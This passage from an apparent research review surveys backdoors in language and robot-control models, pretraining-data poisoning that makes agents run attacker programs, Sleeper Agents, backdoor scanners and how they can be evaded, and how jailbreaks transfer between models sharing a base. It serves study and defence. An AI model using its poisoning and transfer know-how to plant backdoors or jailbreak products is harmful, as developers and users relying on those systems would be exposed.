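The same pattern appears in models that control robots. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in a model with 7 billion weights that turns camera images and plain-language instructions into movements. The trigger was an everyday object. After fine-tuning on clean data, a backdoor designed to last had an average success rate of 95.3% on one set of simulated tasks, compared with 31.7% for an earlier method and 7.8% for a basic one. On a real robot arm, the rates were 79.8%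 for the new method and 36.6% for the earlier one.

These rates measure something different from those for the coding agents. Zhou and colleagues score an attack by how much the trigger reduces the robot's success at its task, with a deduction if the robot also does worse without the trigger. The earlier method was at a disadvantage in this test because it was designed for an attacker who could influence the user's fine-tuning.

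These experiments give developers less reason to expect that their own training will remove an inherited backdoor. Training is fairly likely to remove ordinary backdoors, including any that enter a model by accident through contaminated data, but it is much less likely to remove one designed to last by someone who controlled the weights before release.

### Poison in the pretraining data

An attacker may not need control of the weights to plant a backdoor, because makers of base models collect much of their pretraining text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether an outsider could use this route to plant a backdoor that would survive everything the maker and later developers do.

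The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which at most 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The three stages of this training, all clean, were fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. The researchers tried two kinds of trigger: a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, and ordinary-looking text that could occur in a user's own request.

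For each test prompt, Hu and colleagues sampled 32 responses and counted the attack as a success if any of them contained the malicious command. At the end of training, the ordinary-text trigger succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. The rare string succeeded on 10.5%, 4.0% and 2.1%, respectively. They expect even larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they haven't tested any close to the size of current leading models. Results varied widely between training runs. In three runs of the middle model, the ordinary-text trigger's success rate ranged from 24% to 84%.

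In these models, clean fine-tuning made the backdoor work more often. After pretraining alone, the ordinary-text trigger worked on only 2.9% of prompts for the middle model, because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. After clean fine-tuning taught it the format, the trigger worked on 55.9%, and later training stages hardly changed the result. A company that tested only the raw checkpoint would have seen little sign of the backdoor, much as it would have missed the belief bias that appeared in OLMo and T5 after instruction training.

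Standard tests would not have revealed the problem either. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on general benchmarks and, without the trigger, issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of responses.

However, the attack is not easy to get right. When the researchers wrote the poisoned documents differently, the ordinary-text trigger's success rate on the largest model was 3.2% instead of 92.7%. Cutting the poison to 0.0005% of the data, or 2,500 documents, reduced the rare string's success rate from 20.0% to 1.4% in a single training run. Hu and colleagues cite a finding by Souly and colleagues that, for simpler backdoors, the number of documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training data grow. If that also holds for more complex backdoors, the size of modern training sets offers little protection.

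### What a remaining 7% means

A success rate of 7% sounds low, but an agent may encounter a trigger many times. If each encounter had an independent chance p of success, the probability of at least one success in n encounters would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 0.07, this is 52% for 10 encounters and 90% for 32. But Zhan and colleagues' 7% is the share of contexts in which the backdoor worked (7 of 100), not the probability that it works on each encounter. They had the model choose its most likely next token every time, so the same context always produced the same response. Repeating one of the other 93 contexts would not have made the backdoor work.

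When a product samples its responses at random, each prompt has its own success rate q. The chance of at least one success in n attempts, averaged over prompts, is the average of 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. This is never higher than the result of putting the average rate into the same formula, and it can be far lower if some prompts work often and most never do. Hu and colleagues' results for their largest model show the size of this difference.

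| Trigger | Success per attempt | At least one success in 32 attempts | Expected if all prompts had the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 1.8% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Ordinary text | 50.9% | 92.7% | nearly 100% |

About nine in ten prompts with the rare string produced no success in 32 attempts, while the rest succeeded in about 17% of attempts. These figures are averages over three training runs with different rates, but the differences between runs explain only a small part of the gap. Repeated attempts at the same prompt are therefore far from independent, and the number of different contexts in which a trigger appears matters more than how often it recurs in one of them.

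Independence matters less for the total harm. If a trigger appeared in 10,000 coding sessions as varied as Zhan and colleagues' test contexts, a 7% rate would mean about 700 expected successes, whether or not the sessions were independent. A low rate can therefore still be serious in a widely used base model. But we can't tell from the rate whether two products built on that model would misbehave in the same contexts.

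### Sleeper Agents and attempts at removal

The best-known work on this subject is *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, Hubinger's team trained models to produce a hostile message or write insecure code when a trigger was present. They then tried to remove the behaviour with three kinds of safety training, namely fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour). All three failed, and adversarial training made the backdoor harder to detect.

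Zhan and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning removed most of their backdoor. This needn't conflict with the results above, since the models, backdoors and training all differed, and some of the backdoor survived in both cases. A developer can't rely on either kind of training to make an untrusted model safe.

Later researchers have had more success with methods that target a model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes targeted latent adversarial training, which improved the removal of backdoors when the trigger was unknown. This method disturbs the model's internal representations during training and teaches it to behave well despite the disturbance, instead of searching for prompts that provoke bad behavior.

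It may also be possible to detect a backdoor as it activates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents* in which MacDiarmid and colleagues fitted a linear probe to a backdoored model's internal activity. The probe distinguished inputs that would activate the backdoor from those that wouldn't with an AUC above 0.99, although its training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect detection with a different method in models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights, whose backdoor made them switch language. Suppressing some of the internal features linked to the trigger also stopped the switch. But the features that best detected the trigger were not always the ones that controlled the behaviour, so reliably detecting a backdoor may not provide a way to turn it off.

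### Finding a backdoor before building on it

Ideally, developers would find a backdoor in a base model before building on it, and detection has clearly improved in 2026. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner exploits the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. It first gets the model to reproduce memorised text, then looks for fragments that keep recurring. It places each fragment before ordinary prompts and checks for signs of a trigger, such as the model processing the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt or giving much less varied responses.

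According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to part of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

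Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner with a true rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms among 13, and that rate would make it hard to use on a site with millions of models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's files and works less well when the backdoor's output varies, as insecure code does. The paper assumes that the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, so the results may not extend to backdoors from poisoned pretraining data.

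Hughes and colleagues tested detection on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Their inspector had the weights and knew what kind of harm to look for, but had no clean version of the model for comparison. Three methods that search for prompts likely to produce the harm kept finding general jailbreaks and never found the trigger. A simpler method, which tries candidate strings and ranks them by how often they produce the harm, found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had put the real trigger in the list of about 24,000 candidates. The result shows that an inspector can recognize a trigger after trying it, which is much easier than finding an unknown phrase of several words. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

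Other methods look for the backdoor in the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares a fine-tuned model's weights with its base's and looks for the token that the changes affect unusually strongly. This doesn't require running the suspect model. In two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. However, an attacker who knew about the test could evade it completely without weakening the backdoor.

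Khilar's comparison also requires a base model that the inspector trusts. If the base already contains the backdoor, subtracting the base's weights from the derivative's removes most of the evidence. The method could help a company check a chat model against the raw checkpoint it came from, but it could not show that the checkpoint itself is compromised.

Boisvert and colleagues tried another defence that starts from changes in the weights and monitors the model as it runs. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all harmless web tasks. The researchers had to define "normal" using data that didn't closely match the agents' work, a problem many developers would share. Results on small models also may not carry over to large ones. Khilar cites a weight-based method whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion. An AUC of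 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Khilar cites proofs that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights will reveal. These proofs concern attackers who construct the weights directly. For backdoors that a model learns from poisoned data, however, Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that if ordinary training can teach a model to recognise a trigger, an inspector with access to the weights should be able to reconstruct it.

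## Whether models with the same base break on the same jailbreaks

Researchers have begun to compare, prompt by prompt, which jailbreaks work on models with the same base. Chang and colleagues measured how closely a model's pattern of failures follows its base model, but gave all their models the same post-training. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned released chat models for different tasks, but tested them mostly with prompts built to jailbreak the original models.

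### 150 models with known ancestry

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of small pretrained models. Its makers assembled 25 "data recipes", each a body of text with its own sources and filters, and pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on each recipe three times, producing 75 raw checkpoints. The three runs on each recipe differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the text.

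The researchers then gave every checkpoint the same post-training twice, making 150 models. Each time, they fine-tuned the checkpoint on instructions, including safety examples, and then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. The two versions of each checkpoint differ only in the order of the training examples. Chang and colleagues call them twins, after identical twins, because both inherit that checkpoint's weights.

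The researchers gave all 150 models 3,212 prompts from public test sets. Each prompt wraps a harmful request in a jailbreak. They removed prompts that overlapped with the post-training data. They collected 20 responses per prompt from each model, and a separate model, WildGuard, classified each response as a refusal or not. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent responses that were not refusals. The researchers compared two models by measuring how closely their failure rates correlate across the prompts.

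### Removing the sampling noise

Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a failure rate. If a model fails on a prompt half the time, it could easily fail 7 times in one test and 13 in the next. Even two identical models would therefore have a measured correlation below 1. Chang and colleagues remove this effect with a correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

r_corrected = r / √(R_A R_B)

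R_A and R_B are the reliabilities of the two models' measurements. To find a model's reliability, the researchers split its responses into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones, calculate the failure rates from each half, and correlate the two sets of rates. If that correlation is h, the reliability is

R = 2h / (1 + h)

which allows for each half having only 10 responses. In one data recipe the reliabilities were around 0.945. A measured correlation of 0.930 between twins became 0.984, and one of 0.767 between separate runs became 0.811.

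The correction can be checked on models that should be the same. The researchers post-trained 12 models a second time from the same base, with the examples in the same order, and changed only how the processors divided the work. The corrected correlation between the old and new versions was 0.9999.

### What a shared base adds

The table compares three kinds of pairs of models. A "reliable" jailbreak works on the first model at least nine times in ten. The "weakest tenth" is the 322 prompts on which the first model fails most often. That column gives the second model's failure rate on those prompts as a share of the first model's.

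| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable jailbreaks also reliable on the second | Relative failure rate on the weakest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

The correlation was 0.173 lower between separate runs on the same data than between twins. Changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. In all 25 recipes, twins had the highest correlation, followed by separate runs on the same data and then runs on different data. The lowest correlation between any twins (0.966) was well above the highest between separate runs on the same data (0.857). The researchers found similar gaps in models with 150 million and 300 million weights, and when they used different safety examples.

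The recipes draw on only five source collections, so more distinctive data might have a larger effect. One recipe kept the top 3% of documents ranked by a classifier for educational text. Its models correlated at 0.794 with one another but 0.647 with models from other recipes. For that recipe, different data mattered almost as much as a separate run.

The 75.0% for twins understates how alike they are. A jailbreak with a true success rate of 90% would succeed in at least 18 of 20 attempts only about two thirds of the time, so some jailbreaks counted as reliable in one test would fall short in a second test of an identical model. The other two rows matter more for the argument about shared bases, because they show that a jailbreak that works reliably on one of these models is more likely than not to work reliably on another with a different base and different data.

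Rankings of attacks depend more heavily on the base. Some of the prompts combine 300 harmful requests with 91 jailbreak templates. The most successful template on one model was also the most successful on its twin in 67% of pairs, compared with 27% for separate runs on the same data. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on the first model, the order reversed 2.2% of the time on the twin and 25.3% of the time on a separate run. A company that tests one model and blocks the attacks that worked best may therefore prioritize the wrong attacks for a product with another base.

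The pattern of failures can identify the base. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs and looked for the model in the other set of 75 with the most similar failure rates. They found the right run every time using all the prompts, and 98% of the time using only 50 chosen at random. But they could identify the data recipe of an unfamiliar run in only 24 of 50 cases, even with all the prompts.

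### From correlated rates to joint failures

As explained earlier, how often two models fail together depends not only on the correlation between their failure rates but also on how much those rates vary from prompt to prompt. In the main data recipe, the average failure rate was 49.1% and the variance across prompts was 0.122. Multiplying that variance by the measured correlations (without the noise correction, since the variance includes the same noise) gives roughly the excess of joint failures over independence:

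| Pair | Both fail | Second fails when the first has failed |
|---|---|---|
| If failures were independent | 24% | 49% |
| Separate runs, same data | 33% | 68% |
| Same base | 35% | 72% |

The models broke on the same jailbreaks more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Most of this excess also appeared between models from separate runs, because some jailbreaks are strong and some requests are easy to refuse, whichever of these models receives them. Sharing a base added about two percentage points.

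The shared base has a much larger effect on whether a particular template works unusually well or badly with a particular request. To isolate this, Chang and colleagues estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, separately for each model, and subtracted both. On the prompts that allow this calculation, the advantage of twins over separate runs rose from 0.210 to 0.525. As with the null models discussed earlier, the apparent effect of the base depends on whether prompt difficulty counts as an ordinary cause of agreement.

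These pairs may also make separate bases look more alike than commercial bases are, because all 150 models have the same size, design and post-training. The researchers compared them with OLMo 2 1B, which the research institute Ai2 pretrained separately and post-trained in nearly the same way. Their average correlation with OLMo 2 1B was 0.636, well below the 0.779 between different recipes in the main experiment.

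### How often models break

The data recipe affects how many jailbreaks work, though it hardly affects which ones do. It accounts for 49% of the variance in the models' average failure rates, compared with 32% for the base model within a recipe and 19% for the order of the post-training examples. The recipe's share is uncertain (12% to 70%) because there were only 25 recipes. With a different judging model, it fell to 23% and the base model's share rose to 49%.

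The weakest part of the study is how it judged responses. The classifier WildGuard marked 52.8% of responses to the jailbreaks as failures, but the researchers' own labels on a sample suggest that the true figure is nearer 28%. Most of the errors were refusals misclassified as compliance. Such errors could inflate the measured similarity between models with the same base, because these models often write nearly identical responses, and WildGuard might misclassify both in the same way.

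To test this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written them. By their labels, failure rates correlated at 0.635 between twins and 0.479 between separate runs, before any noise correction. The difference was 0.156, with a plausible range of 0.036 to 0.294. WildGuard's labels gave a difference of 0.203 on the same responses. The twins' extra similarity is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The joint failure rates above, which rely on WildGuard, are too high in absolute terms.

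### The finished weights matter more than the seed

Twins share their starting weights, the order of their pretraining text and the finished checkpoint. To find out which of these makes them similar, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed. Reusing the seed should repeat the same computation, but processors add numbers in slightly varying orders, and in a short test the weights of such runs differed from the first step onward.

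After the usual post-training, the original and the two reruns had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another, only slightly above the 0.814 for separate runs on that recipe and far below the 0.985 for twins. Sharing only the starting weights, or only the order of the text, made no measurable difference.

So the similarity comes from the particular weights a training run produces. A company that downloaded another company's checkpoint would get nearly the same pattern of failures, but one that repeated the training with the same data, code and seed would get a noticeably different pattern.

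In a further experiment, the researchers found a direction in each model's internal activity that is associated with refusing, and measured how far each prompt moved the activity along it. They then changed one model's value for each prompt to match that of a model from another run. This closed 49% of the gap between how similar the failures of separate runs usually are and how similar those of twins are. When they assigned the values to the wrong prompts, the two models became less alike. In the one recipe tested, about half of the difference between runs therefore seems to depend on how strongly each model represents a given prompt as something to refuse.

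### Twins are not products

The twins were fine-tuned on the same data in a different order. No two competing products are that similar. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested run identification only across seeds of one post-training recipe, not across different fine-tunes. For two companies' products, 0.984 is probably an upper limit rather than an estimate.

Real products probably fall well below it. Refusal can differ greatly between models with the same base when their fine-tuning data differ, as it did among Cao and colleagues' derivatives. Chang and colleagues also cite a finding by Lu and colleagues that branches of one pretraining run can refuse differently after identical post-training, even if only the last 1% of their pretraining text differs. A company that continues pretraining, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, changes far more than that.

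The twins' base was also a raw checkpoint, whereas many companies start from a chat model that already refuses harmful requests.

### Derivatives trained for different tasks

Tan and colleagues studied that second situation. They fully fine-tuned eight released chat models, seven with 7 or 8 billion weights and one with 13 billion, on each of five datasets: two of general instructions, two of coding tasks and one of school maths. The 40 derivatives still refused nearly all plain harmful requests, so a general loss of refusal can't explain a successful attack on them. Cao and colleagues had found that one of the same datasets, Alpaca, often weakened refusal, so the training settings presumably matter.

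The attacker in this study has the parent's weights and knows which parent the product came from, but can't query the product before the attack. The researchers generated jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests on the parent and measured the share that worked on both the parent and a derivative, which they call the transfer success rate.

They first used GCG, a standard method that follows the parent's gradients to find text that makes the parent more likely to comply. They then developed a method tuned to the whole family, in which the attacker fine-tunes copies of the parent on tasks other than the target's and favours jailbreaks that look likely to survive such training.

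| Parent model | GCG: success on parent | GCG: transfer to derivatives | Tuned method: transfer to derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 24.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 24% | 9.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 12.4% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43% | 17.2% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 48% | 17.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 30.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 64% | 24.4% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 72% | 39.6% | 85.6% |

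The transfer rates are averages over the five derivatives. They can't exceed the success rate on the parent, because a jailbreak has to work on both models to count. Dividing the second column by the first shows that roughly 36% to 56% of GCG's successes on the parent carried over. Light fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose therefore stopped about half or more of these jailbreaks. When the researchers ran GCG directly on the derivatives, with full access to their weights, it succeeded 29.6% to 70.2% of the time.

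The tuned method did much better, partly because it is a stronger attack on any model. On Llama 2 7B, it succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 45% for GCG. About 80% of those successes carried over to the derivatives, compared with 54% for GCG. Both improvements contribute to the rise from 24.4% to 69.6%. The gain in carry-over is more relevant here because it suggests that some weaknesses survive fine-tuning much better than others and that an attacker can find them using the parent. Carry-over was lower on a second set of requests, where the tuned method broke Gemma every time but had a transfer rate of 54.4% to Gemma's derivatives.

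### More training and larger models

When Tan and colleagues added reinforcement learning from human preferences to the derivatives trained on Alpaca, the tuned method's transfer rate fell by only 5 to 13 percentage points, to between 54% and 76%. The rate changed little when models were trained with low-rank adapters instead of full fine-tuning, when weights were stored at lower precision, or when the learning rate and number of passes through the data varied. A safety reminder in the prompt lowered it by only 2 to 5 points.

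The researchers also tested two 70-billion-weight Llama models and found a transfer rate of 52% to 64%. There is little other evidence on shared jailbreaks in models well above 13 billion weights. However, they trained these two only with adapters, so the result doesn't show how much transfer would survive full fine-tuning at that size. None of the derivatives had anything like the continued pretraining and large-scale reinforcement learning behind Composer 2.

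### Matched and mismatched parents

If jailbreaks built on a parent model often work on its derivatives, the models may share a particular weakness, or the jailbreaks may simply work on most models. To distinguish these possibilities, Tan and colleagues also tested each parent's jailbreaks on derivatives of the other parents, using only derivatives trained on Alpaca.

Jailbreaks usually worked best on models fine-tuned from the model they were built on. But with the tuned method, many mismatched pairs of source and target still had transfer rates above 60%. Jailbreaks built on Qwen 7B worked better on DeepSeek's derivative than on Qwen's own. Transfer also depended on the source model, and jailbreaks built on Llama 2 13B transferred to other families only about 37% of the time on average. A shared base therefore tends to raise transfer, but jailbreaks can also transfer without one.

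The contrast is sharper with GCG, the weaker, standard method. In one test, the researchers generated jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna, another model from the same base, and tried them on all 40 derivatives. The jailbreaks worked 40.2% of the time on derivatives of Llama 2 7B and 0.6% to 21.8% on the other seven families. The 0.6% was for Llama 2 13B, which has the same maker as Llama 2 7B but its own weights. Llama 2 13B is also hard to jailbreak with GCG in general, so not all of the difference is due to the base.

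These results fit those from the twins. Both studies found substantial overlap between models with different bases, and more between models with the same base. How much more depends on the attack. A jailbreak that exploits something most chat models share transfers only slightly better between models with the same base, while one fitted closely to a single set of weights may hardly work on any other model.

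Jailbreaks also transfer better among merged models that share a base. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a study by an overlapping team, reports average transfer rates of 61.3% to 89.1% across merged models in six families, and much weaker transfer between families.

### What nobody has measured

Neither study measured how often two independently adapted products fail together. Chang and colleagues used a suitable measure, but their models did not differ in purpose. The derivatives Tan and colleagues tested did, but the main results compare each one with its parent rather than with the others.

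The rate at which jailbreaks transfer from a parent model to each of its derivatives doesn't show how often the same jailbreak works on both derivatives. GCG broke Llama 2 7B on 45 of 100 requests. If both sets of results come from the same prompts, 26 of those 45 also broke the derivative trained on Alpaca, and 27 broke the one trained on CodeAlpaca, a coding dataset. The number that broke both could be anywhere from 8 to 26. If the prompts that worked on each derivative were scattered at random among the 45, about 16 would have broken both. If the derivatives' failures were independent across all 100 requests, the expected number would be 7, so the overlap must be at least slightly larger than that. But some overlap is inevitable because the researchers selected prompts that had worked on the common parent.

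Tan and colleagues came closest to comparing two products. They used their tuned method to build attacks on one derivative of Llama 2 7B, tried those attacks on the other four, and describe the success as moderate but consistent. An attack can therefore transfer between products that share a base but were trained differently. The result doesn't show how often two such products would both fail on prompts built for neither.

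The missing experiment would cross base models with purposes, much as Itzhak and colleagues crossed them with instruction data. Researchers would use the same three datasets to turn each of several bases into, say, a coding assistant, a legal assistant and a general chatbot, then test all the products on the same jailbreaks. The most informative comparison would be between products with the same base and different purposes. If their failure rates still correlated at around 0.98, the base would largely determine which jailbreaks work. If the correlation fell to the level of products with different bases, a customer would gain almost nothing by insisting on separate bases.

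At a small scale, this experiment would take little compute, because Chang and colleagues have released their post-trained models and anyone could fine-tune the twins for different tasks. Larger models would not require new pretraining either, since existing chat models could serve as the bases, but that version would leave some doubt about whether the weights or the data caused any similarity. Separating the two takes repeated pretraining on the same data, and Chang and colleagues cite a figure of about 15,000 processor-hours for each run of a model with 7 billion weights.

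A second version should start from raw checkpoints and give each product different refusal training, as separate companies would. The results from the twins suggest the raw checkpoint would still have some influence, but the size of that influence is unknown because every pair in the main comparison learned to refuse from the same examples.

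## Why some attacks carry over to related models and others do not

Many jailbreaks work on several models, even ones with different bases, while others work only on the weights they were built on. Gupta and colleagues attribute part of this difference to where an attack enters the model. Input attacks change the model's input, such as the words of a prompt, while representation attacks change the numbers the model computes from that input. They argue that input attacks can transfer between separately trained models, but that representation attacks transfer only if the models' internal coordinates are similar, as they usually are in models lightly fine-tuned from the same base.

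Someone who types into a chatbot can't edit its internal numbers, so most products are never exposed to a pure representation attack. The distinction between text attacks and representation attacks still matters, because uploaded images can behave more like edits to the representation than like text.

### Two networks with the same function

The argument starts from a simplified network. It turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and computes its output as a weighted sum:

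f(x) = w · φ(x)

Take any invertible matrix Q, and build a second network with the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw. Its output is

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

so the two networks compute the same function from different internal numbers.

If an attacker adds δ to the input, both networks compute w · φ(x + δ), and the attack does exactly the same harm to both. If the attacker adds δ to the representation instead, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by

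(Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ)

The harm is equal only if w · (Qδ) = w · δ, which an arbitrary Q won't usually satisfy.

For example, suppose the first network represents an input as (5, 2) and has weights w = (1, 0), so its output is 5. The second network represents the same input in reverse order, as (2, 5), and has weights (0, 1), so its output is also 5. Adding (−3, 0) to each representation lowers the first network's output to 2. The second network's output stays at 5 because its weight on the changed number is 0.

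Gupta and colleagues also work out how much harm to expect if Q is a random rotation or reflection. The strongest representation attack of a given size on the first network points along w. The share of its effect that reaches the second network is

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖²

which is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Its average is zero, so half the time the attack pushes the second network's output the wrong way. Its typical size, ignoring the sign, is about √(2/(πH)). Several models with 7 or 8 billion weights have H = 4,096, which gives 0.012, or 1.2% of the original effect. The chance that even a tenth of the effect survives, in either direction, is at most 2 exp(−(H − 1) × 0.1² / 2), or about 3 in a billion.

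For a lightly fine-tuned model, Q should be much closer to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. If fine-tuning turned w by only 25 degrees, about 91% of the attack's effect would carry over.

The proof shows that shared behaviour is enough for input attacks to transfer, but not enough for representation attacks to do so. Real models differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, and no two products compute exactly the same function, so experiments are needed to test how well the proof describes them.

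### Testing the distinction

Gupta and colleagues trained 10 small image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Changes to an image's pixels that fooled one classifier fooled the others about as often, or slightly less. Changes to the numbers in one classifier's internal layers could fool that classifier just as well, but they fooled the others far less often. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the classifiers' representations had not diverged much at that point.

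The researchers then used soft prompts to attack eight language models with about 1 to 14 billion weights. A soft prompt is a series of learned vectors (80 in this case) that the attacker inserts before the user's text. The vectors don't have to correspond to words. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model mostly had no effect on the others.

However, soft prompts transferred consistently among the 13 related versions of Llama 3 described earlier. Many worked as well on another version as on the one they were built on, whether the other version had more training on the same dataset or was trained on a different one. Unrelated models are more like the two networks in the proof, because they can arrange texts similarly but in different coordinates.

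The soft prompts were unreliable even on the models they were built on, and results varied widely between attempts. The related models had also received only light fine-tuning, so heavier training might weaken the transfer.

### Image attacks on models with shared parts

Image attacks are a harder test of this account. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 40 open models that read both images and text. These models join a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model through a small connector that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use. The researchers adjusted an image until the attacked model gave harmful answers to a wide range of requests. This worked on every model they attacked, but the images had almost no effect on other models, even those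 with the same image encoder or language model. Images built to jailbreak eight models at once worked on all eight but not on any other model.

They then tried models that were nearly identical. Four had the same encoder, the same language model and the same initial connector, and their training data overlapped. An image built on one raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. (The score, from an AI judge, reflects how harmful and how helpful the answers are.)

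Continued training can weaken an attack even when the architecture and the data stay the same. The researchers built an attack image on a model that had gone through its training data once, then tested it on later versions of the same model. After three passes, the score was about 40%, only 10 points above the score without an attack.

The attacks failed completely on one close relative of the attacked model. Its makers first trained the connector alone and then trained it together with the language model, while the attacked model's makers trained both together from the start. Even attack images built using eight close relatives failed on the resistant model, although they worked almost perfectly on the other targets.

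Gupta and colleagues think the connector explains these failures. They found that no two of the models they compared represented images similarly just after the connector, though models with the same language model did by the final layer. When they skipped the connector and attacked the vectors entering the language model, the attacks transferred. The language models therefore seem to share weaknesses that an image made to attack one model can't reliably exploit through another model's connector.

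Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image attacks may also fail to transfer because an image gives the attacker too much freedom. There are roughly 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens, but the number of possible images at the size they used has about 1.9 million digits. An attacker may therefore easily find an image that exploits quirks of only one model. This could be part of the explanation, since soft prompts also give an attacker enormous freedom. But it doesn't explain why the same kind of attack transfers between closely related models and not between unrelated ones, whereas shared coordinates do.

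However, calling images "representation-like" only describes the failure of image attacks to transfer, without deriving it from the proof. An image is an input, and the proof shows that any input attack transfers between models that compute the same function. The failed attacks therefore show that these models compute different functions on heavily altered images, even if they describe ordinary photographs similarly.

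Text jailbreaks did transfer between image-reading models. Gupta and colleagues built them on two models at a time and tried them on 14 others, where success ranged from 0% to 100%. Transfer seemed stronger between models with the same language model, while sharing an image encoder made little difference. So if two companies each attach their own connector to the same text-only base, their products might be vulnerable to the same text jailbreaks but not the same image jailbreaks. If both companies fine-tune the same released model that already reads images, their products also start with the same connector and may share both vulnerabilities.

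The 2024 result doesn't show that current products are safe from image attacks. Other researchers have made images that transfer, for example by putting meaningful content in the picture or pursuing a narrower goal than a general jailbreak. Most of the largest models are also now trained to process images and text together from the start, without an attached connector.

### Similarity without shared coordinates

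Text attacks don't need shared coordinates, but they do seem to work better between models that organise texts in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion weights. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that a model represented most similarly. The similarity of two models is

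(neighbour pairs found in both models) / (neighbour pairs found in either)

This measure stays the same if one model's representations are a rotated copy of the other's.

The researchers gave every model 10,329 jailbreak prompts and collected 10 responses to each. For each pair of models, they defined a jailbreak's strength on the first as the average harmfulness of its responses, and counted the jailbreak as successful on the second if its most harmful response scored at least 0.5 out of 1. They then calculated an AUC, which here is the probability that a jailbreak that succeeds on the second model is stronger on the first than one that fails.

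A jailbreak's strength on one model always predicted its success on the other reasonably well when the two models were very similar, but only sometimes when they were less similar. High similarity therefore seems to be enough for the same jailbreaks to stand out on both models, but it isn't necessary. The relationship was tighter among the six models with at least 14 billion weights, but this may be partly because three of them were related Llama models with 70 billion weights. Like a correlation between failure rates, an AUC doesn't measure how often two products fail together.

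Similar models often share training data as well, so this comparison can't show that similarity causes transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to make models more similar. In each of three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model (the student) to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, while keeping the student's own refusals of harmful requests. The largest increase in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42, or from an average of about 44 shared neighbours out of 100 to about 59. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then succeeded more often on the model it had imitated, although the student was never trained on that model's answers to harmful requests.

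Imitation clearly increased transfer in these pairs, but greater similarity may not have caused the increase. Transfer and similarity changed differently during training, and imitation could raise both without one causing the other. The result still supports the view that products can share weaknesses without sharing a base model. For instance, Inkling was trained on text from Kimi K2.5, which might make some jailbreaks that work on Kimi more likely to work on Inkling, depending on the amount of that text and the later training.

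Whether a jailbreak survives fine-tuning depends partly on features already present in the base model. Tan and colleagues trained linear probes on the internal activity of Llama 2 7B to predict which jailbreaks would transfer to its derivatives, using results from four derivatives as labels. In the deeper layers, the probes predicted transfer to a fifth derivative with around 75% accuracy or more, even when that derivative was the only one trained on maths.

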